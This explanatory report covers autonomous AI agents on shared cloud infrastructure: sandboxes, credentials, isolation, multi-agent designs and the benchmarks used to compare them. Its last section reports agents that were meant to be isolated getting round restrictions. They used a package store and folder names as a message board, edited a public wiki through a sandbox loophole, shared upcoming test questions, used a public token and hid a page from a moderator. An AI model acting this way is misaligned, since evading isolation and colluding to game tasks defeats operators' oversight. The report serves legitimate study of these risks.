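# Autonomous AI agents on shared cloud infrastructure: cooperation, oversight and governance

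## AI agents in the cloud and what they share

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can complete a task with many steps without a person directing each one. Several companies sell agents as cloud software. A customer describes a task, and the agent works on it in a data centre, often alongside many other agents that run copies of the same model. Each agent normally has its own workspace, but the workspaces share accounts, software repositories, caches and networks, through which one agent can sometimes affect what another does or what information it has.

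*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), divides an agent's loop into three steps. The model plans how to make progress, acts with its tools and observes the outcome, then starts again. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no such loop. The agent's model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns that text into actions such as running a command or opening a web page, and feeds the results back as new input.

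An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task and its own context, which is the text it works from, such as instructions, earlier steps and results. A provider can start thousands of instances from one set of weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. These instances tend to respond similarly to similar inputs, but each has only its own context, so Reid and colleagues count each one as a separate agent.

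### One task from request to shutdown

OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) announced a service, in public testing since September 2026, that runs agents for software developers. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, the agent receives a file with the amounts 10, 20 and 30, adds them up and saves the total.

The developer's application sends a request that names the model, describes the task, includes the file and specifies a sandbox, a computing environment meant to limit what a program can reach or change. Here the sandbox is a Linux workspace with one to four virtual processors. OpenAI's service creates it, installs any software packages the developer listed, copies in the file and runs the developer's setup commands. If one of those commands fails, the agent does not start. The request also sets whether the sandbox can reach the whole internet (the default), none of it, or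 up to 100 named hosts. The example turns network access off because addition does not need it.

The loop then begins with the harness sending the task to the model, which runs outside the sandbox. The model returns a tool call, in this case a short Python program. The harness passes the program to the sandbox and sends the output back to the model. The model then reads the saved file to check it and finishes.

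Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why the company keeps the parts of its service separate. An early version put the harness, the sandbox and the event log in one container (a walled-off compartment on a server), so when the container failed, the session was lost. The log is now stored outside the container, so a new harness can read it and resume from the last event. If a sandbox fails, the model receives only a tool-call error. The design also lets one agent hand its sandbox to another, so agents can share sandboxes too.

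An agent that has to read bug reports on the code-hosting site GitHub may need an access token. OpenAI keeps such tokens in a vault outside the sandbox where the agent's code runs. The code sees only a placeholder, which a proxy replaces with the real token when a request leaves the sandbox for an approved host. Anthropic also moved its tokens out of the sandbox, because in its early design a prompt injection (text planted to mislead the model) could expose them just by persuading the model to read its own environment. These arrangements protect the token from theft, but the token's permissions still determine what the agent can do on GitHub during the session.

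When the agent completes a turn, OpenAI's service publishes the contents of an output folder as fixed copies, which the developer can download even after the sandbox is gone. The service may delete the sandbox after an hour without activity or keep-alive signals, or the developer can delete the session sooner. Stopping everything takes more than one action. Closing the stream of progress reports does not cancel the task, and deleting a stored credential neither revokes the token at GitHub nor ends a session that is already using it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an idle cloud machine pauses after a few minutes with its files intact, and Anthropic may later reclaim it. Anthropic warns that a user who then reopens the session gets the conversation back but not the commands that were still running.

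### The parties

The provider develops the model or sells the agent as a service. The cloud host supplies the computers, storage and network the agent runs on. The deploying organisation is the customer that gives the agent its task, data and permissions. The user is the person who asks for a particular piece of work, often an employee or client of the deploying organisation. An affected third party has no part in the arrangement but bears some of its consequences, like the owner of a website that an agent overloads. The operator of a group of agents is whichever party sets up the group and makes its rules.

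One company can fill several of these roles. With the Agents API, OpenAI always runs the harness, while the customer chooses whether to use OpenAI's machines, its own, or those of a partner such as Cloudflare or Oracle. A laboratory that tests its own models is both provider and deploying organisation. Which party can see or stop an agent therefore depends on the arrangement.

### What separate agents still have in common

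A shared service is a system that several agents can use, such as a package store, a code repository or a database. Shared state is data in such a service that one agent can change and another can later read. Agents also share many things that contain no shared state.

| Shared resource | Can one agent read what another wrote? |
|---|---|
| Model weights | No. Running a model does not change its weights. |
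| Compute quota | No, though an agent may notice that others have used it up. |
| Package store | Yes, if agents can upload files to it. A visible record of downloads also gives something away. |
| Environment cache | Normally only what the setup script saved, not an agent's later work. |
| Prompt cache | No, though response times can give something away. |
| Code repository | Yes, once the first agent has pushed its changes and if the second has access. |
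| Job queue or database | Yes, if both have access to the same entries. |
| Credentials | Not in themselves, but agents with the same login can often read each other's files. |
| Public web | Yes, if a site publishes what an agent typed or posted. |

Common weights matter even though they are not a channel between instances. Reid and colleagues point out that a flaw in one specification repeats across every instance made from it, which doesn't happen in a workforce of people who think independently. Training is also an exception to the first row, because a developer that trains a model on what earlier instances did carries some of their behaviour into later ones.

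Compute quotas link agents more loosely. Claude Code's cloud sessions, for instance, share usage limits with everything else in the customer's account, so ten parallel sessions reach those limits faster than one.

An environment cache saves a prepared workspace so that later sessions start quickly. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, the saved state lasts up to 12 hours, and in business accounts everyone with access to the environment shares it. Anthropic reuses its cache for about a week. Both companies save the state after the setup script has run and before the agent starts, and Anthropic states that packages an agent installs mid-session do not carry over to other sessions. An agent's work can reach later sessions through the code repository, however, because each Claude Code session starts from a fresh copy that includes whatever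 earlier agents committed to the branch it copies.

Shared credentials are easy to overlook because they hold no messages. An Anthropic customer can attach a key to a cloud environment, and the key then works for every session in that environment, no matter who started it. Two agents that cannot see each other may therefore both have access to the same outside account. If they share a login, the account's records may not show which agent did what.

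*Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, a March 2026 post from Anthropic, describes agents that left traces on the public web while taking BrowseComp, a test of web research. Some commercial sites automatically turned search queries into permanent pages, with the query spelled out in the address. According to the post, later agents could read these addresses, some of which contained earlier agents' guesses, though not the answers. One agent correctly inferred that other agents had been searching for the same puzzle. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* compares this to the scent trails ants use to coordinate. The mechanism is similar, but ants act on their trails, while agents could learn little from the leftover queries except that others had already looked.

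### Isolation between customers and within one

Cloud services put much of their effort into keeping customers apart. Codex runs its cloud tasks in containers that, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, prevent access to unrelated data. Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, considers containers too weak for this work because they share a kernel, the core of the operating system. An agent that broke out of one container could reach the files and credentials in others. Cognition's *What We Learned Building Cloud Agents* (2026) recommends a separate virtual machine, with its own kernel, for each session. Cognition has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells such a system, but the technical argument is sound regardless. Anthropic also gives each Claude Code session a fresh virtual machine.

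Prompt caches can leak information between customers. When two requests begin with the same text, OpenAI can reuse the computation for that opening, which makes the second response cheaper and faster to start. If customers share a cache, one can time a response and infer that another recently sent the same opening. Gu reported this kind of leak, described in *Timing Attacks on Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, to the affected providers in October 2024. Within 60 days, several had made changes, such as no longer sharing caches across organisations.

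That remedy does not affect sharing within an organisation, which is usually deliberate. Customers want a team's agents to start from the same prepared environment and use the same keys. Cognition lists as a requirement that each session inherit the permissions of the engineer who started it, so two agents working for one engineer can reach the same systems. A service can therefore keep every customer's data private and still leave a single customer's agents with many ways to affect each other.

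Some of those ways are sanctioned channels, which the operator provides and permits for communication, such as a messaging tool. An unsanctioned channel is one that agents make out of something provided for another purpose. Both kinds can use the same technology. A folder where agents leave each other notes is a sanctioned channel if the operator set it up for that, and an unsanctioned one if the operator meant it for software packages.

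### Two agents and a package cache

Suppose an organisation runs agents A and B in separate sandboxes with no internet access. Both can install software through an internal package cache, which fetches a package from the public registry the first time an agent requests it and keeps a copy for later requests. A is working on telescope images and requests a library for reading them. B has an unrelated task and later uses the same cache.

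If the cache displays its contents, B can see that someone has fetched the library, and perhaps when and in which version. B can infer that another agent exists and is probably working with telescope images. A can learn similar things about B by checking the cache again later, without either agent sending the other a message. If the cache hides its contents, B could still request the library and time the response. A quick reply would suggest that the cache already held a copy because someone had requested it, but wouldn't reveal who.

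If the login that both agents use also permits uploads, B can save a small file containing a question, and A can find it and save another with the answer. The agents then have an unsanctioned channel, though neither has left its sandbox, because each has only contacted a service it had permission to use.

OpenAI had routed package installation for its research systems through an internal store, partly to reduce its agents' direct contact with the outside world, and it gave the agents a common login. In May 2026, during training runs, agents began to leave each other notes in the store, which OpenAI found they could do without a software vulnerability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July, agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another noticed package requests from other sandboxes in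 the same store, and about 1,200 of the agents ended up on an improvised message board. All of these agents belonged to OpenAI, so isolation between customers was irrelevant.

### How many agents run together

The most precise figures for a large group of cooperating agents come from OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI solved the problem in September 2026. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 concurrent agents and reached the result about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, the word fragments in which models write. That averages eight or nine messages and roughly 400,000 tokens per second over the 88 hours, far more than any human staff could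 read as it appeared. OpenAI allowed agents to message others in their own group, and it passed useful findings from one group to another. A related problem about fluids without viscosity took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours.

Few organisations could pay for such a run. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) cites OpenAI executives who put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Laboratories also launch many agents at once without intending them to cooperate, and OpenAI's July tests involved tens of thousands.

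Figures for commercial use are vaguer and come mostly from sellers. OpenAI counts millions of people who use Codex and its office product, ChatGPT for Work, but this doesn't show how many agents are running, since one person may start many or none on a given day. Cognition reports managing thousands of virtual machines at once. According to Grannis (2026), in *Ask OCTO*, every customer who spoke to one member of Google Cloud's technology office at the company's 2026 conference was running agents in some form, and a colleague described agents interacting within and between companies.

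Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, found much less of that interaction in mid-2026. Organisations had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose, apart from coding agents that start helpers for parts of a job. The sample was small, but Reid and colleagues had no agent platform to sell, and their account is the more believable guide to ordinary businesses. They did find that the documents, calendars and code people in a company already shared were a common way for those people's agents to interact without anyone connecting them.

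## How agents are set up to work together

An orchestrator is an agent or program that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents, called subagents. A coding agent acts as an orchestrator when it starts helpers for parts of a job. An operator can also let agents work as peers, with none in charge, and give them a shared message forum or code repository. All of these are sanctioned channels, but they differ in what the agents learn from each other and in who resolves conflicts in their work.

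### An orchestrator with subagents

Many orchestrators decide during the task how many subagents to start. According to *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests models as orchestrators, the orchestrator chooses each subagent's role, model, tools and starting text. The subagents then work at the same time and report back.

Anthropic's 2025 research feature was an early commercial example of agents working together. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes how it handled requests such as finding every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. A lead agent wrote a plan and saved it outside its context in case the context filled up. It then started subagents and gave each an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and limits on what to cover. Each subagent searched the web independently and returned its findings. The lead agent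 combined them, started more subagents if something was missing, and passed the finished text to another agent that added citations.

These agents exchanged only assignments and reports. The subagents did not see each other's work, so the lead agent had to notice when two reports disagreed and choose between them.

This arrangement depends heavily on how the lead agent assigns work. Anthropic's lead agent at first gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's searches on 2025 supply chains. Early versions also started 50 subagents for simple questions. The lead agent could not redirect a subagent that had gone off track, and it waited for a whole set of subagents to finish before continuing, so one slow search could delay everything.

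Coding subagents usually share files as well. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, studied OpenAI's Codex on tasks that required building a whole program. A Codex subagent has its own conversation but works in the same container and folder as the main agent, so each can change code that the others rely on. The main agent has to combine the parts, and many failures occurred where the parts connected. In one run, the main agent wrote the core of an interpreter for the programming language Lua and assigned each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. Some libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, but no agent had provided it. A single agent passed 76 tests that the team failed, and 69 of them needed that access.

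The main agent can also break finished parts during assembly. One main agent building a compiler added a check that rejected any string followed by a line break, a pattern found in every import line. Its own 27 tests missed the fault because they all used one-line programs. Two of the 30 long team runs ended with a program that did not build, compared with none of the 38 long single-agent runs.

An orchestrator also has to read the reports its subagents send back. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats the size of a model's context as a hard limit on how many reports one agent can take in. Developers have still increased the number of subagents, partly through training. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained the orchestrator of its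 Kimi K2.5 model to run up to 100 subagents, and its successor K2.6 can run 300. The training reward combined task success with bonuses for parallel work and for finishing. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) had predicted that training would replace handwritten roles. Such training may also make agents more likely to contact others without being asked.

### Peers with a common forum

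When agents work as peers, no agent assigns work to the others. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 45 agents received the same prompt to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum. The agents chose where to search, reviewed each other's findings and submitted them to a separate arbiter agent, which decided whether each finding was valid and new. Over time, the agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of vulnerability.

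Agents can post whatever they choose on the forum, which gives them much more freedom than subagents that only report upwards. But nobody in this test had the authority to tell an agent to search somewhere else. The arbiter could only rule on submitted findings.

Anthropic compared the swarm with its standard method, in which agents work independently and each searches an assigned part of the code. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The swarm found about 9.9 vulnerabilities per million tokens and the independent agents about 3.2, so the swarm looks about three times as productive per token.

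However, Anthropic sent the independent agents only to the core directories of each project, while the swarm could search anywhere. About half of the swarm's findings were outside the core.

| | Independent agents | Swarm, all findings | Swarm, core directories only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | 21 | 266 | about 133 |
| Tokens | 6.5 million | 27 million | 27 million |
| Vulnerabilities per million tokens | 3.2 | 9.9 | about 4.9 |

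Anthropic considers the two methods comparable within the core directories, though the swarm still comes out about 50% ahead there. The true gap could be larger, since the swarm's 27 million tokens include those it spent elsewhere. But "about half" is a rough figure, and the other method had only 21 findings, so a few more or fewer would change the ratio considerably. Most of the original threefold gap came from the freedom to search outside those directories, which an operator could also give to agents that never communicate.

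Only 12 vulnerabilities turned up in both searches. The swarm missed nine that the independent agents found, even though it could search the same directories and used four times as many tokens, which is a good reason to use both methods. The choice of model also mattered a great deal, since a swarm of Claude Opus 4.8 agents found just 41 vulnerabilities.

A forum suits searching for bugs because one agent missing a bug does not spoil another's work. Groups do worse when they have to combine what each member knows. In another of Anthropic's tests, four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as which candidate to hire. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, but individual agents knew other facts that should have led the group to the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models.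 A single agent that had all the facts was almost always right. Agents in the groups could share the decisive facts, but either did not mention them or did not insist on them once the group seemed to agree.

Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. When Anthropic asked each agent in a swarm to create something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects then ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other. Giving agents a forum doesn't make their ideas more varied when they all start from the same model and prompt.

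### Peers editing a common repository

Programmers have long used repositories to work on the same code at the same time. Agents can do the same, communicating mainly through the code. Each agent takes a copy, edits it on its own branch and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the branch into the main version. Git, the program that manages most repositories, combines the two versions automatically if their changes do not clash. If two branches change the same lines in different ways, someone has to rewrite one of them or abandon it.

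When Git merges two sets of changes, it checks only whether the text edits conflict. If one agent renames a function while another adds a call to it under the old name, the changes may merge without warning and still break the program. Tests can catch this if they cover the call.

Giving each agent its own files does not always prevent merge conflicts. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) examined 715 pairs of branches. In 47.3% of the textual conflicts, the two agents had written to different files, probably because a branch also carries changes that its agent inherited from elsewhere. The paper recommends using easily obtained signals, such as file lists, to plan the work, but relying on a trial merge to determine whether two branches are compatible.

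In a test, Anthropic gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a browser-based text fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each swarm had a forum and a repository. Anthropic tried five of its models and measured how many pull requests the agents merged and how much they worked on each other's code.

| Model | Pull requests merged as swarms grew from 10 to 80 agents | Work on shared code |
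|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | The merged fraction fell steeply. At 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 and left most of them open. | Agents changed the same files, but their changes often conflicted and they then abandoned them. |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | The fraction fell less. At 80 agents, they still merged most. | Very little. The typical agent wrote nearly all the code in its files. |
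| Claude Sonnet 5 | The fraction stayed high. | More than the other models, though still not much. |

To measure code sharing, Anthropic took each file an agent worked on and calculated the proportion that other agents had written. It then averaged these proportions, giving more weight to files that the agent had mostly written itself. Suppose an agent wrote 90 of the 100 lines in one file and 10 of the 100 lines in another. Other agents wrote 10% of the first and 90% of the second, so the agent's score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. An agent scores zero if it works only on files that contain no one else's code.

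Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had high merge rates, but these alone don't show that the agents learned to cooperate. Agents that keep to their own files rarely conflict, so their pull requests merge easily whether or not the parts fit together. For example, a game's fighting system and map could both merge easily but remain unconnected because no agent had worked on both. A low merge rate is a sign of trouble, but judging cooperation also requires some measure of how much the agents built on each other's work. Only Sonnet 5 did reasonably well on both merge rate and building on other agents' work.

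None of the swarms made a good game. The games ran at speeds unsuited to people and had interfaces players could not understand. Anthropic attributes this partly to the models' poor taste in games, so the games' quality is weak evidence of how well the agents coordinated.

Anthropic also tried to organise the swarms through prompts. One version told the agents what kinds of teams to form, and another named one agent as chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. Neither made much difference. A title in a prompt gives an agent less control than an orchestrator has, since an orchestrator starts its subagents and decides what goes into the final result. Running on the same model didn't help the agents divide the work either. In an early version where all the agents started at the same time, 18 out of 30 created a branch with the same name.

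### Connecting agents to tools and to other companies' agents

These arrangements depend on one operator running all the agents and being able to give them a common forum or repository. Agents that use another company's tools or delegate work to its agents need an agreed format for requests and replies. Two open protocols provide most of this. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) describes the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as the vertical link between an agent and its tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) as the horizontal link between agents.

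An agent may need to look up a customer's order in a company's database. The company runs an MCP server, a program that lists the actions it offers. The agent's harness shows this list to the model, which returns a call with the order number. The harness sends the call to the server, which runs the query and returns the result. Without a common protocol such as MCP, the developers of each agent would have to write a separate connection for each tool.

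Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and transferred it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. The protocol's largest revision appeared in July 2026. Previously, a server had to keep track of each session, so an agent's later requests had to reach the same machine or one that shared its memory. Now each request contains everything needed to answer it, so any copy of the server can respond. Google's *Scaling AI agent infrastructure with the MCP stateless updates* (2026) explains that the old design did not suit the millions of concurrent queries its teams expected. A server can now also return a handle for a long job so that the agent can check on it later, even after a crash (McCaffrey, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, 2026).

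Developers call the new protocol "stateless", but that describes only the connection. The database behind the server can still hold shared state.

MCP is widely used. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counted over 950 servers in the company's directory. The download count includes automatic installations, so it doesn't show how many agents use the protocol.

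A2A is for requests that another agent may need hours to complete, or may refuse. Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent wants a quote from a supplier's agent. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the steps. The purchasing agent first fetches the supplier's agent card, a file at a standard web address that lists what the agent can do and how to log in, and then sends its request in a message. The supplier's agent can answer at once or open a task with its own ID. If the request omits the quantity, the task pauses in a state called "input required" until the purchasing agent supplies it. The task ends when the supplier's agent completes or rejects it, when it fails, or when someone cancels it. A completed task returns the quote as an "artifact", the protocol's word for any finished product.

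The purchasing agent sees only what the supplier's agent returns, not its reasoning, memory or tools. This suits companies that don't want to expose their systems, but neither company can follow all of the work its agent has relied on. A2A also provides no arbiter for disputes about quality. If the quote looks wrong, the purchasing agent can ask again or go elsewhere, but the two companies have to resolve anything beyond that themselves.

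The messages agents send each other lack some information that would help them. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, the data company Eon describes using the A2A protocol to link parts of an internal assistant. Its engineers found that the protocol did not pass on the identity of the person who had asked a question, or enough about an answer's sources for somebody else to check it. They would choose A2A again, which seems reasonable because the alternative was to design a separate connection for each agent.

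Google announced A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. The first stable version followed in March 2026, with signed agent cards that let an agent verify whose card it is reading. In August the project joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation. By November, version 1.0.1 was the stable release and version 1.1 was nearly ready. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026) reports that the number of supporting organisations tripled in a year, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built it into their cloud services. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), Huawei uses it to connect the assistant in its operating system with agents inside apps.

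Announcing support is easier than implementing it, though, and Rijo counts only five of 22 AI firms as users of A2A. There are also many competing protocols for finding agents, identifying them, carrying their traffic and letting them pay for things. The analyst David Mooter calls this a "land grab" in *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026). IBM's protocol for communication between agents has already merged into A2A, and others may follow. For now, MCP is close to a standard for tools, while A2A is the leading candidate for communication between companies' agents.

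### When a team is worth the extra cost

A team of agents usually uses more tokens than a single agent, so some of its advantage may come from the extra tokens. Anthropic's 2025 multi-agent research system scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on the company's own test, but such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. A fair comparison would allow the single agent as many tokens as the team.

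Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates that budget for a debate, in which K agents answer a question and then read each other's answers and revise their own, over T rounds in total. The debate uses as many tokens as this number of independent answers:

KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

Here r is the fraction of tokens in one independent attempt that the model writes rather than reads in the prompt. The first term covers the agents' own turns, and the second covers the answers they read from each other. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, the total is 10 + 10 = 20. The debate should therefore be compared with a majority vote among 20 independent answers rather than with a single answer, which would prove little.

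A much smaller vote is often enough. In results from Choi and colleagues that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote on five answers 74.7%. The vote also took less computation than the debate because the agents didn't have to read or revise anything. The same pattern appeared across nine published studies, where teams beat one quick answer in 123 of the paired comparisons but lost that lead in 53 of them when compared with a set of sampled answers.

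There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. If all agents receive the same prompt, their messages cannot contain information about the right answer that the prompt did not already contain. To state this formally, let Y be the right answer, S the material that every agent sees, X₁ to X_K the material that only one agent sees, and H the record of everything the agents write to each other. I(Y; X | S) stands for how much X reveals about Y to someone who already knows S. Then:

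if I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | S) = 0, then I(Y; H | S) = 0

This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem that says processing information cannot add to what it reveals about something else. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) use the same theorem to argue that one agent uses a fixed reasoning budget more effectively than a team does. In their tests on questions that require several linked facts, single agents matched or beat teams with equal budgets.

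The theorem assumes that a model uses its context perfectly, which no model does. A model can lose track of information in a long context, and further thinking can help it find what it missed in the prompt. Tran and Kiela therefore expect teams to catch up with a single agent when that agent uses its context badly. If the agents hold different facts, communication can give them new information, but Anthropic's groups of four showed that they may still fail to use it.

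These comparisons mostly concern questions with a definite answer. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied longer tasks that involve tools. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, and gave single agents and teams the same total number of steps. The table gives average success rates for four of the six tasks. The peers in this study debated in rounds, and each sent messages to all the others.

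| Task | One agent | Orchestrator with subagents | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 32% | 34.7% |
| Office work | 62.9% | about 62% | 66.4% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

Financial analysis is easy to split among agents, because they can look into different filings and news at the same time. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the last. A single agent would look up a recipe, move the materials into place and craft the item. A team assigned one agent to find the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the item. Only the third agent was necessary, and messages between the agents used up steps that the task needed.

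Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than single agents on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The tendency is loose, as the peers' small gain on office work shows, and the statistical model behind it explains only 37% of the variation in results. It also comes from tests of models like GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have overtaken. The exact threshold is therefore less useful than the reason for it, which is that coordinating a team takes about as much effort when there is little left to gain as when there is a lot.

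Lyu and colleagues provide the best evidence on current models, at least for coding. On 30 randomly chosen programs, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 76.2% of the hidden tests alone, at an average cost of $5.69, and 77.4% with subagents, at $18.32. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol gained 4.7 percentage points from using subagents, but more than half of that gain came from a single program. Two runs of the same set-up on the same program differed by about seven points on average, so neither gain is very reliable. At equal cost, a single agent did as well as one with subagents, or better.

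Teams helped more on hard programs, where subagents added an average of 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because the single agent stopped as soon as its own checks passed. When Lyu and colleagues added one sentence telling the single agent to test the original program thoroughly before writing its own version, it gained 6.7 points. The added sentence raised the cost by 50%, compared with 275% for subagents. A few programs accounted for much of both gains, as the median gain was only 1.3 points with the added sentence and 4.9 with subagents. With GPT-6.1 Sol, which checks its work for longer without being told, the average gain from subagents fell to 2.8 points.

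In runs of many hours, single agents tended to get stuck making small edits to code they had already written. Starting a fresh session with an empty context usually restored progress, and cost much less than using a team. On a program that displays changes between files, the team still did clearly better at equal cost, perhaps because it divided the code into modules while the single agent kept nearly everything in one file. On a compiler, the team did worse. There were only one to three runs of each kind, so these results are best read as case studies.

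Teams can also save time if the parts they write are useful before they are joined. In a task to write a Python library, where the tests checked each module separately, a team had passed 47.2% of the tests after five minutes, compared with 16.9% for a single agent. The team had no early lead when writing complete programs, because nothing worked until the main agent had connected the modules.

A team is therefore most likely to be worth using when the work splits into parts that hardly depend on each other and the results are easy to check. Finding software vulnerabilities and doing mathematics with computer-checked proofs both fit this description. Google (2026) reports that teams of agents on its Antigravity platform solved seven open problems in mathematics and computer science, including one whose proof the Lean proof checker verified. For tightly connected work like most programming,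 it makes more sense to start with one agent, tell it to check its work and give it a fresh session when it stalls. A team is worth trying after that if the task is still too hard, if meeting a deadline matters more than saving money, or if no single agent has permission to see all the data.

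## How agents meant to be separate begin to communicate

An agent cannot write to other agents if it does not know they exist. An unsanctioned channel therefore often begins when an agent saves a file or edits a page for its own purposes, and a shared service keeps the result. Another agent finds this trace and infers that it has peers. If it replies there and some agent reads the reply, the place has become a channel. Agents that arrive later copy the earlier posts, using the same place and much the same format.

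Biologists call coordination through traces stigmergy. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word in 1959 for termites, which build nests without a plan because each pellet of mud that one termite puts down prompts others to add more. Like termites, agents don't need to meet to coordinate this way, since an instance that runs for an hour can leave a file that lasts for weeks. Unlike termites, agents can also leave traces in plain language, including questions.

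Anthropic's agents left search queries on commercial websites, and one agent inferred from them that it had peers, but search queries are poorly suited to conversation. OpenAI's agents communicated much more in May 2026, in two places at about the same time.

### Notes in the package store

On 8 May, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it could not open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to get outside material through OpenAI's internal package store, one of the few things it could reach. The attempt failed, but OpenAI found that the agent had incidentally left a file behind.

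On 12 May, an agent in a different run could not get a protein database file it needed. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file and that a note in the store might reach that agent. It wrote: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

OpenAI does not report that this agent had seen the file from 8 May. It seems to have guessed that it had peers without finding any trace of them, so a channel can also begin with a deliberate message to nobody in particular. A day later, another copy of the model in the same experiment needed the same file but searched the web instead, which it was allowed to do through a controlled cache. It then tried Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, with a user's access token that was already public.

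Also on 13 May, other agents that were probing the store began to find notes requesting information or files. They added their own notes, exchanged messages, and over time came to use the store as a message board. OpenAI gives no date for the first reply, but agents were reading each other's notes five days after the accidental file.

In early July, after heavy use by agents had brought the store down, OpenAI withdrew the common login from new work and limited the requests agents could make. On 8 July, agents found another way to leave text there, in folder names. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agent that started the main July board was asking for help with an impossible task. Within a few hours, over 50 agents had joined and sent more than a thousand messages.

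### A message board on a public wiki

The other channel was on the open web. Four researchers released collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on 4 September 2026. It reconstructs the channel mainly from the edit history of DSEWiki, a German-language programming wiki that people had edited only 20 times in the past decade.

The agents were answering timed questions about statistics, usually five in a row. In one example, an agent had 15 minutes and 44 seconds for the first question. It then waited 43 and a half minutes for the second. During the wait it could search the web, but it did not know what the next question would be. When that question came, it had about a minute to answer.

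An agent that learned the next question during the wait could use the time to look up the answer, and agents further along in the same sequence already knew that question. *Agents coordinating without being told to*, a commentary on the case by the company noze, quotes one request, which refers to US states: "If you are ahead on the same sequence, please append later states here." According to noze, the task did not mention other agents. That is plausible, but the researchers saw only the agents' posts, not their prompts or chains of thought.

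OpenAI meant these agents to read the web but not write to it, and the sandbox blocked the type of request that websites normally use to accept posts. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) explains that some very old wiki software also accepts edits through the type of request used to open a page. The restriction therefore didn't prevent agents from editing those wikis.

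The first known attempt to edit a public wiki came on 11 May, and the first successful edit of DSEWiki on 24 May. At first, the agents posted lists of links useful for their tasks. A moderator cleaned up the pages on 2 June. On 16 June, activity jumped and agents began to address each other directly. Three days later, an agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and it made a backup page with a name starting with ZZZ so that the page would last longer. The posts stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

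Accounts of the case differ in their numbers because they count different things. The researchers counted about 18,000 posts across all the sites they examined. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* puts about 17,000 of these on DSEWiki. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits, which is compatible with either total. Willison counts about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June alone. All these figures may be somewhat low, since DSEWiki keeps only edits of more than 64 characters and some deleted pages on other sites cannot be recovered.

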